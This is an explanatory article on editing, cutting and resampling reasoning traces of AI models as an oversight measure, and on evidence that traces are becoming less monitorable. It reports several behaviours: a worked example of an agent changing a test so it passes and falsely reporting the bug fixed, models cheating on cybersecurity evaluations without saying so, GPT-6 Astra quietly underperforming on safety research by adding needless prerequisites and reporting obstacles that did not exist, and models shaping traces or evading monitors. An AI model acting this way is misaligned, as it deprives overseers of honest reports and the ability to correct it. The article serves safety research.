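# Editing, cutting and resampling steps in an AI model's reasoning as a safety measure

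## What it means to edit, cut or resample a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. This intermediate text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Because the trace is ordinary text written before the answer, someone else can read it in time to intervene. In the safety measure described here, a reviewer, either a person or a weaker model that the developer trusts, reads the trace as it appears. If the reviewer finds a suspicious step, the reviewer rewrites it, cuts the text back, or has the model write the passage again.

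The model doing the task is the more capable of the two, and it is called the untrusted model because no one assumes it will behave well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists monitoring among the measures that can limit harm even when a model is misaligned, which roughly means that it pursues something its developers did not intend. Researchers have not settled how far a weaker overseer can monitor a stronger system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists combining humans with trusted weaker models as one of its research frontiers, and describes monitors in general as imperfect and vulnerable to attack.

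### How a trace comes about

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the computation runs again on the longer sequence. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) sets this out for reasoning models in two stages. Write $x$ for the task prompt, $r_i$ for the $i$-th token of a trace with $k$ tokens, and $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the answer. Then

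$$r_i = \mathrm{LM}(x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}), \qquad y_j = \mathrm{LM}(x, r_1, \dots, r_k, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Each token of the trace depends on the prompt and the trace so far, and each token of the answer depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far.

The model's input contains no separate record of who wrote each token. If someone replaces a sentence in the reasoning trace and restarts the model from the edited text, it processes the new sentence the same way it would have processed the old one. The model retains nothing of the deleted sentence, because its internal state is computed entirely from the current text. It can still arrive at the same idea again from the same prompt.

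For most purposes a token is too small a unit to review. A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence. With steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an answer or action $a$, the probability of a whole run is

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n, a \mid x) = P(s_1 \mid x)\,P(s_2 \mid x, s_1)\cdots P(s_n \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})\,P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

Each step appears in the formula first as something the model produces and then, in every later factor, as something the model's output depends on. Changing $s_3$ leaves the first two factors alone and can alter everything from $s_4$ onward. The formula allows for this dependence but does not determine how strong it is, and a later factor may be much the same whatever $s_3$ contains.

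### Three operations on one trace

Take an invented case. A coding agent, which is a reasoning model that can run commands and change files, has to fix a bug in an invoicing program. An invoice lists three items at 35.996 each. The right total, rounded, is 107.99, but the program returns 108.00 and an automatic test fails. The agent writes:

1. The test expects 107.99 and the program returns 108.00.
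2. The function rounds each item to 36.00 before it adds them up.
3. Two other reports use this function, so changing it means checking those as well.
4. It would be quicker to change the expected total in the test to 108.00.
5. Then the test passes and I can report the bug as fixed.

The action $a$ is a change to the test file and a message that the bug is gone. Customers still receive wrong invoices. A reviewer reading along would want to stop at $s_4$. The prefix is the part of the trace that the reviewer keeps and the model continues from, in this case $s_1$ to $s_3$.

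In an edit, the reviewer replaces a step with text they chose, or inserts a new step. For example, the reviewer might replace $s_4$ with $s_4'$: "The expected total is right, so the rounding should happen once, after the addition." The reviewer must also discard the old $s_5$, because it followed from the original $s_4$. The model then continues from $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4'$ and writes a new fifth step and a new action. In an insertion, the reviewer keeps $s_4$ and adds a sentence after it, for instance that changing the test would leave the invoices wrong.

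Truncation deletes the trace from some step onward and adds nothing. Cutting at $s_4$ removes the shortcut but keeps the diagnosis in $s_2$. The operator can then make the model act immediately on the shortened trace or let it continue reasoning.

If the same model goes on reasoning from the kept prefix, this is called resampling. The model picks each token partly by chance, so the second $s_4$ may differ from the first. In one draw, the model might plan to move the rounding and rerun the two reports. In another, it might plan to loosen the test until it tolerates a difference of one cent, which is the same evasion in other words. If 30% of draws from this prefix contain some version of the evasion, a single redraw avoids it 70% of the time. If the share is 95%, the reviewer will usually get the evasion again.

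The choice of cutting point also matters, even in a trace this short. Step $s_3$ is true and useful, but it gives the agent a reason to take the shortcut. Resampling from $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone might avoid the shortcut, but the agent might then forget to check the other two reports.

Unlike the reader of this example, a reviewer has to decide about $s_4$ before $s_5$ exists. *Thinking Intervention* describes such decisions with a function that takes the prompt and the unfinished trace and returns either a signal to leave the trace alone or a new partial trace to replace it. All three operations fit that form. An edit returns the trace with a step changed or added, a truncation returns a shorter trace, and resampling happens when the model continues from that shorter trace. In the simplest version, a program checks the latest tokens for a fixed string such as "wait" and appends a prepared sentence,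 which takes no judgement about meaning. A safety reviewer, however, has to judge whether $s_4$ is a passing thought or a plan, and has to do so before the agent acts, because changing the trace after the agent has saved the test file does not restore the file.

The operations also differ in whose words end up in the trace. Resampling produces on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. A reviewer's own sentence may be off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write it there. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that this difference affects how much the model's later behaviour shifts.

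### Where the idea came from

On 3 August 2022 the safety researcher Tamera Lanham posted a proposal called *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Language models at that time reasoned step by step mainly when prompted to. Lanham proposed making them reason this way and overseeing what they wrote, to catch deception, power-seeking and other reasoning that people would disapprove of. The plan needed tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, models that could pass those tests, and then a way to oversee the reasoning.

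In the original proposal, Lanham imagined automated tools, possibly simpler than the model they monitored, that would scan the model's reasoning in real time before it took any action. If a tool found something objectionable, it would block the action and raise an alarm, but it would not try to repair the reasoning so that the model could continue. Lanham noted that people can write to the reasoning as well as read it, but wanted to use this for testing. Lanham also considered training models toward reasoning that people approve of, and warned that this could teach them to disguise their reasoning.

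The tests followed eleven months later, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as a dialogue assistant, eight multiple-choice tasks that ranged from grade-school science to algebra. They collected 100 reasoning traces for each question and split them into sentences, with an average of four per trace. Then they altered the traces and checked whether the model's answers changed.

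In one test, truncation, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did little to produce it. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

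Another was an edit that deliberately introduced an error. A second model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, and the first model continued from there. In one worked example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The altered sentence gave the second figure as 20% instead of 24%. The model used the false figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the answer options, and then chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly nearer. The false sentence had therefore affected the final answer. The ranking across the eight tasks was nearly the same as under truncation.

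The other two tests examined whether the trace improved accuracy through something other than its plain content. In one, a model that could not see the question reworded the opening sentences. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. In the other, replacing the whole trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, so the extra computing time that a longer text allows did not explain the benefit either.

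One result suggests that strong models may be harder to steer through their reasoning traces. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did, apparently because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing anything down. On a separate set of addition problems, larger models relied on the trace less, and models relied on it more as the sums got harder. Lanham and colleagues concluded that how much a model relies on its trace depends on its ability relative to the task. They also cautioned that they had no independent view of the model's real internal process to check their results against.

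These were diagnostic experiments, in which the researchers put errors into harmless traces to see whether the errors had any effect. A safety edit instead tries to remove something bad. The fact that a false number can ruin a calculation that was going well doesn't mean that a good sentence will fix a run that was heading toward a bad outcome.

The models have changed too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when an ordinary assistant is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Training for reasoning models, by contrast, mostly rewards the final answer and leaves the trace unsupervised, so the trace can contain intentions that the answer would conceal. The figures from 2023 are therefore weak evidence about present systems. Researchers still use the methods,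 though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a whole trace with an ellipsis, and *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) deletes selected paragraphs so that a game-playing model has to choose its move again.

### Why results for outputs need not carry over

AI control, a neighbouring field, has studied what reviewers can do with an untrusted model's finished outputs and actions. In broad terms, its experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that such intervention can improve safety substantially, according to the survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), and with a favourable trade-off against usefulness, according to the overview in *The Oversight Game* (2025). This reference does not cover how researchers ran those experiments.

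Editing a reasoning step gives a reviewer less control than editing an output, because the step affects the result only through what the untrusted model writes next. If the reviewer replaces the agent's change to the test file with a corrected rounding function, that function goes into the program regardless of the agent's goal. If the reviewer instead replaces a reasoning step with $s_4'$, in the notation above, the untrusted model still writes $s_5'$, every later step and the action $a'$. The edit changes the odds of a given result but doesn't guarantee it.

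Editing a reasoning step has an advantage for a weak reviewer, because writing "round once, after the addition" takes far less skill than writing the new function and making sure it doesn't break two other reports. The stronger model still does the hard part. Editing is worthwhile if the problem is visible in the trace, the step influences the result, the change lasts, and the overhead is acceptable.

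One argument that the trace will show the problem rests on how these models are built. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only upward through the layers. To get from a late layer back to an early one, it has to leave the model as a written token and come in again as input. Korbak and colleagues infer that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory, and that people can by default read what is there. They distinguish this need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so.

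The invoicing agent falls on the weaker side of that distinction. Changing one number in a test file doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, so a reviewer can read $s_4$ only because the model happened to write it down. Another model might make the same change without writing down its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the most serious harms, those that need planning ahead and avoiding detection, require extended reasoning, but they leave the question open. They also accept that even on hard tasks, a trace may contain only the harmless-looking parts of the reasoning. A model may also do damage as a side effect without considering it. Its trace would then contain nothing incriminating, and the reviewer would have to foresee the consequences unaided.

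A reviewer who only wants to block an action needs just a visible problem in the reasoning, but editing a step works only if that step also influences the result. Suppose the agent was already going to change the test as soon as it had read the error message, and $s_4$ merely put that into words. The sentence would be excellent evidence of the agent's plan, but rewriting it wouldn't stop the agent from changing the test. The working-memory argument implies that an agent doing a hard task uses some of the information in its trace, but not necessarily this particular sentence. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest perturbing traces and measuring how often the output changes.

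An edit can work at first and still fail later. Suppose the agent reads that the expected total is right and starts on the rounding function. Three steps later, it returns to the two other reports and writes that, all things considered, updating the test would be simpler. The prompt hasn't changed and $s_3$ is still in the prefix, and together they led to the shortcut the first time. The edit's effect has to last for the rest of the trace despite their influence. With an agent, it often has to last much longer, because each action brings new results and more reasoning.

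These losses multiply, so three success rates that each sound tolerable can combine into fairly weak protection. Suppose 100 runs would end badly without intervention, and the trace shows the problem in 80 of them. If the edited step influences what follows in 40 of those, and the change lasts to the end in 20, the reviewer has prevented 20 of the 100 bad endings. The numbers are invented and optimistic, because in this example the reviewer never misses a bad step that the trace shows.

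The last condition is that intervening must do enough good to justify its drawbacks, some of which affect runs where nothing was wrong. A reviewer who stops harmless steps will interrupt good work and may make sound reasoning worse. Rewriting also takes computation. If the reviewer cuts a 200-step trace at step 20, the model has about 180 steps to write again. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be worth having where resampling takes little computation. The same monitor would be a nuisance if the agent had to wait for a person to write a replacement sentence after every alarm. The developer could always give the task to the weaker trusted model instead, so intervening is worthwhile only if the stronger, untrusted model still does the job better after the cutting and rewriting.

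## Checking whether the trace shows the problem

A reviewer can act only on what the model writes down. If the invoicing agent changes the test file without writing $s_4$, the reviewer has no sentence to replace.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. That definition is broader than an editor needs, because someone editing the reasoning needs the evidence to be in the trace. Someone who only wants to block the agent's change to the test file can find the evidence in the change itself.

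### The 2025 case and its warning

About 40 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, signed the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. It argues that long chains of serial reasoning must pass through the written text, which gives reviewers a reason to expect the text to be worth reading. Its subtitle also calls this opportunity fragile. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which builds on the same argument, names two ways the opportunity could be lost. Developers could change what they reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever scored well is strengthened. They could also move to latent reasoning, where the model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words, so that a model reasoning entirely this way would leave no sentences to edit.

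The same paper proposes easy-to-run measures for two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed for the answer. If the invoicing agent writes "exp→108, green, close", the trace contains the plan, but a reviewer might not recognise it. If the agent instead writes $s_1$ to $s_3$ in clear English and then changes the test, the trace is legible but omits the decisive sentence. Any generally capable language model can score both properties from a prompt, so a developer can track them from one model to the next.

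### What the traces of recent models show

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, reports a substantial drop in how much the reasoning traces reveal.

The tests behind that finding all have the same form. Astra does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions, for instance a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took. The rest ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. The score combines the monitor's miss rate $m$ with its false-alarm rate $f$:

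$$g^2 = (1-m)(1-f).$$

A monitor that flags everything has $m = 0$ but also $f = 1$, so it scores zero.

Monitors that could read the traces still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But when monitors saw only the trace, Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length.

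Even then, two tests still showed a gap, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that include a patient's opinion. The researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. This may be worse for an editor than an empty trace, because each sentence can be reasonable on its own, leaving a reviewer no particular reason to stop at any of them.

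AISI also tested the legibility of Astra's reasoning before release. It could generally understand the raw reasoning, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. AISI also found preliminary evidence that legibility got worse in the later turns of multi-step tasks. The public interface provides summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Even when a summary is available, a reviewer outside the company who sees only that summary has no sentences from the actual trace to replace.

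OpenAI still considered the model fit for release. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and that most of the worrying monitoring results come from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Both points are fair, but neither gives a reviewer more reasoning to read in the trace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI reports that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes good test results a weaker guide to its conduct elsewhere.

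### How far a model can reshape its trace

A reviewer can notice an empty trace, but a trace that the model has shaped may look normal. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is the share of traces in which a model follows an instruction about what its reasoning should contain or how it should look. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning when a user asks would probably struggle to keep a whole plan out.

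Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, from OpenAI and several universities, introduced a test of this ability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. It contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, like a hard science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords, or adding a given word to every sentence. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, when told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote in its trace that it had broken the instruction, and then used the word four more times.

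Press accounts of the range differ. The Decoder reports scores from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models under 10%. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the same minimum but a maximum of about 15.4%. The difference doesn't affect the main comparison, because The Decoder reports higher scores, from 37.8% to 69.3%, when the instruction concerned the models' final output instead.

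The March results also suggested that training helped the reviewer, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Longer traces and harder tasks also lowered it.

That reassurance lasted about six months. OpenAI ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control on its newer models and compared traces of similar length, because a model that writes less would otherwise score higher for that reason alone. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction at these rates:

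| Model | Traces successfully controlled |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI's own test gave higher numbers but the same ordering, with 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when the system card came out. OpenAI was fairly confident that its grading had put no significant direct pressure on the traces.

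Following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and its report gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Even recent models struggled to keep to an instruction over tens of thousands of words. Still, reviewers can no longer argue, as they could in March, that a normal-looking trace is roughly uncensored because the model is barely able to censor it.

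### Reasoning that the model never writes

Besides controlling the reasoning it writes, a model can also need to write less of it. AISI measures this by having models answer competition mathematics problems without any working, and it expresses a problem's difficulty as the time a strong student would need. In its pre-release tests, Astra succeeded half the time on problems at the 30.9-minute level, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be inflated if some of the problems had been in the training data. 凤凰网 reports that by December AISI's estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, and that no model it had tested before Astra had exceeded about 6 minutes.

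The 2025 argument applies only to tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. According to these figures, that limit has risen by a large factor within one generation of models. The invoicing agent's shortcut was always well below it, and much less trivial misconduct may now be too. The argument does seem to hold above the limit. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that take little written reasoning.

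The mathematics results are part of a broader survey that AISI published on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. It follows up a forecast in *Loss of Oversight* (May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews.

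In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when the base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. The researchers call controllability and the ability to reason without a trace imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models scale. Better text prediction is nearly the whole aim of the first stage of training, so a developer can't easily give it up to keep traces readable. Two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, had also signed the 2025 paper.

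A trace can leave out a problem even when the model isn't trying to hide it. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and found that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not reason about the cheating in their traces, and that some wrote hardly any reasoning for that step. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. The amount of reasoning written before each action is up to the model, and a shortcut may not need much.

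### Underperformance without a visible decision

In August 2026 OpenAI researchers noticed that Astra was oddly bad at some of their safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company published its findings on 4 November. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, in most of these sessions the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

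To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden rubric. Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no difference.

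The researchers then removed runs according to what the model had written, and measured the gap again:

| Runs excluded (each row adds to the one above) | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Traces that state an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Traces that express even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

In the third row, excluding every trace that contained a stated intention to hold back changed the gap by only 0.3 points. Reviewers look for this kind of step, but one who caught and successfully edited every instance would probably have left most of the problem in place.

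The last row looks more promising because it suggests that most of the affected traces contained some sign of trouble, but ethical doubt is a poor target. In employees' everyday use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of its traces on safety-related tasks, and explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests. That is about thirty traces with doubt for every such decision. People also want a model to have doubts about dangerous-looking tasks, and preferably to express them. The exclusions also show only an association. Removing doubtful traces also removes the tasks that provoked the doubt, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that deleting the doubtful sentence would have restored the work.

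OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was holding back strategically. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but can't rule out motives that never appeared in the traces. An instruction to be careful, which a safety reviewer might easily think to insert, made the gap 50% larger.

The habit seems to have grown during training. IT之家 reports that the gap between the two framings was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and later widened to 6 points. OpenAI also found that, in certain tests, one of the graders scoring the model's attempts rated quietly reduced help above both an open refusal and a complete job. The researchers could not establish that this grader caused the habit.

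Anyone who judged that run by its traces would have seen a large improvement. Lanham had warned in 2022 that training a model toward approved reasoning could teach it to disguise its other reasoning. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training a model on traces that reviewers have edited carries a related risk.

### When there is no suspicious step

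If problems often go unwritten, a clean trace is weaker evidence that a run is safe. With invented numbers again, suppose 100 of 10,000 runs end badly, so the reviewer could put the risk at 1% without reading any traces. Suppose also that the reviewer catches every bad step that appears in a trace and never raises a false alarm. If 80 of the bad runs show the problem in the trace, the other 20 are among 9,920 runs with clean traces, a risk of 0.2%. If only 30 show it, the other 70 are among 9,970, a risk of 0.7%. Better edits would not help with those 70 runs, because the reviewer would see nothing to edit.

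In OpenAI's tests, monitorability generally improved with longer traces, so it may help to run the model at a higher reasoning effort, although this leaves more text to read and more to regenerate after a cut. The developer can also check which tasks the model needs a trace for by having it attempt them without one. If the model succeeds at a task only with a trace, a reviewer can expect at least part of the work to appear there. If it can also do the task without one, as the invoicing agent surely could when changing a single number, the reviewer may have to check the change to the file instead.

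## Checking whether the written steps drive the result

Suppose the reviewer finds $s_4$, the sentence about changing the expected total, in the invoicing agent's trace. Rewriting it is pointless if the agent would change the test anyway. The developer can't tell whether the agent would by reading the sentence, so they run the model again from the prefix $s_1$ to $s_3$, many times with $s_4$ in place and many times without it, and count how often the agent changes the test in each case.

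### Comparing runs with and without a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this procedure into a measure called counterfactual importance. For a step $S_i$, they generate 100 continuations from the prefix that ends with $S_i$ and 100 from the prefix that stops just before it, where the model writes a replacement, $T_i$. Often $T_i$ only restates $S_i$, so the run doesn't show what happens without the step. The researchers therefore score how similar the two sentences are in meaning, using a model that turns sentences into comparable lists of numbers. They keep only the runs where the similarity is below the median for sentence pairs in their dataset.

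Write $p(a)$ for the share of runs with the step that end in outcome $a$, and $p'(a)$ for the share among the remaining runs without it. Counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

For each outcome, the formula divides the probability without the step by the probability with it, then takes the logarithm. It averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability without the step. The result is zero if the step makes no difference and grows as the two distributions differ more. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

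Suppose the agent changes the test in 60% of runs with $s_4$, and in 20% of runs where it writes something different at that point. Then

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} \approx -0.2197 + 0.5545 = 0.3348,$$

or about 0.33 nats. For comparison, a step that raised the share from 20% to 25% would score only 0.007.

The score measures how much a step changes the outcomes, but not whether the change is good or bad. A step that lowered the share of bad outcomes from 60% to 20% would score 0.38, so a reviewer who looked only at the number might delete a sentence that was making bad outcomes less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that shifts among irrelevant outcomes can inflate the score. For example, if the agent has several harmless ways to fix the rounding, a step that only makes one of them more likely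 still counts as important.

Du and colleagues instead measure a step's advantage, which is the probability of an outcome with the step minus the average probability over everything the model might write next, including the same step again. In the invoicing example, suppose the model writes some version of $s_4$ in 90% of draws. The average probability of a changed test is then $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, so the advantage of $s_4$ is 4 percentage points. If the model writes it in 10% of draws, the average is 0.24 and the advantage is 36 points.

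A reviewer can use the advantage to estimate the average gain from a single plain redraw. The counterfactual difference, 40 points in both versions of the example, is closer to the gain when the thought does not come back. It is harder to estimate when the model often repeats the step, because at 90% repetition only about 10 of the 100 resampled runs are left to count. The similarity filter might also wrongly count a plan to tolerate a one-cent difference as a different sentence, which would make $s_4$ look less important than it is.

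The procedure takes a lot of computation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. With 100 continuations from every sentence, each covering half the trace on average, mapping a single trace would take around 30 million tokens. A developer can do this on a sample of tasks before deployment, but it is hardly practical while an agent is waiting to act. With an agent, someone also has to classify how each run ended, which is easy if the agent changed a test file and much harder if it did poor work with no obvious signs.

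### Few steps matter, and they are hard to spot

Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier one had more counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

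One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first takes a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. The chance of a correct answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. The calculations that follow mostly carry out that decision.

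The truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used misses the importance of sentence 13, because a model forced to answer at that point hasn't done the conversion yet and can't state the result. Across the 20 traces, forced answers made calculations look most important. This gives a reviewer a reason to stop at "it would be quicker to change the expected total" rather than wait for the lines that make the change. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 20 traces by one model on one kind of task.

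In a study with much more data, Du and colleagues took 180 mathematics questions from six benchmarks, generated ten answers to each with small Qwen3 models, and ran 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the share was even lower when the model used its longer thinking mode. Nearly every answer to the hardest problems contained at least one consequential step, while easy problems often had none.

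Consequential steps are hard to spot by reading. In one geometry trace, the model writes twice that it may have made an error. The first time, nothing changes, but the second time it finds a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the chance of reaching its final answer rises from 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data.

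Tracing influence by following the apparent logic of the text doesn't work well either. *Thought Anchors* also includes a method that blocks the model's access to one sentence and records which later sentences become less predictable. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared these measured links with the logical links visible in the text and found that the method predicted the logical links no better than picking the nearest sentences did.

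Traces are also redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after researchers altered an important step, the model could often still recover the right answer from the other steps. A deleted idea can also reappear when the model continues its reasoning, and *Thought Branches* measures this separately as resilience.

### Planting a sentence and watching the answer

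The 2% figure comes from comparing the model's own steps with its own alternatives, so it doesn't limit the effect of a sentence inserted from outside. Several experiments have tested that effect directly.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted new intentions into models' reasoning traces. They gave three open models 50 requests, each with one item that almost always appears in the answer, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They split 45,000 generations equally between untouched traces, traces with an extreme hint (avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans) and traces with a plausible one (avoid him because pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). Without a hint, the expected item appeared in over 99% of answers. With a hint, it appeared in 26% to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's answers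 and 7% to 14% of the two Qwen3 models' answers.

When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, the models rarely gave the planted reason. After extreme hints, they gave it 1% to 18% of the time, depending on the model. A reviewer therefore can't learn from a model's own explanation whether an edit worked.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, falsified one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

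| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the planted step mattered more on harder tasks. Differences in the kinds of errors used don't fully explain this, since changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The ordering is more certain than the exact figures. Two people who rechecked a random sample put Gemma's rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but they still found lower rates on MMLU (15%) and school mathematics (zero).

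The third model is closest to the systems a safety reviewer would face, because it descends from a model trained to reason. It followed planted errors much less often, partly because it recovered from them. Jia and Mu could not run models of 70 billion parameters or more, so their results don't show how this changes in larger models.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested whether larger models rely more on their written steps. The task has four lettered boxes that change places in a series of swaps, and the model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but possible one and checked whether the model's answer followed from it. Among Qwen3 models, the answer followed from the edit 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. The rate also rose with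 size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Small models often lose track of the boxes even without an edit, but among models that could do the task, the trend held when Xin counted only problems where the model's steps had been correct up to the edit.

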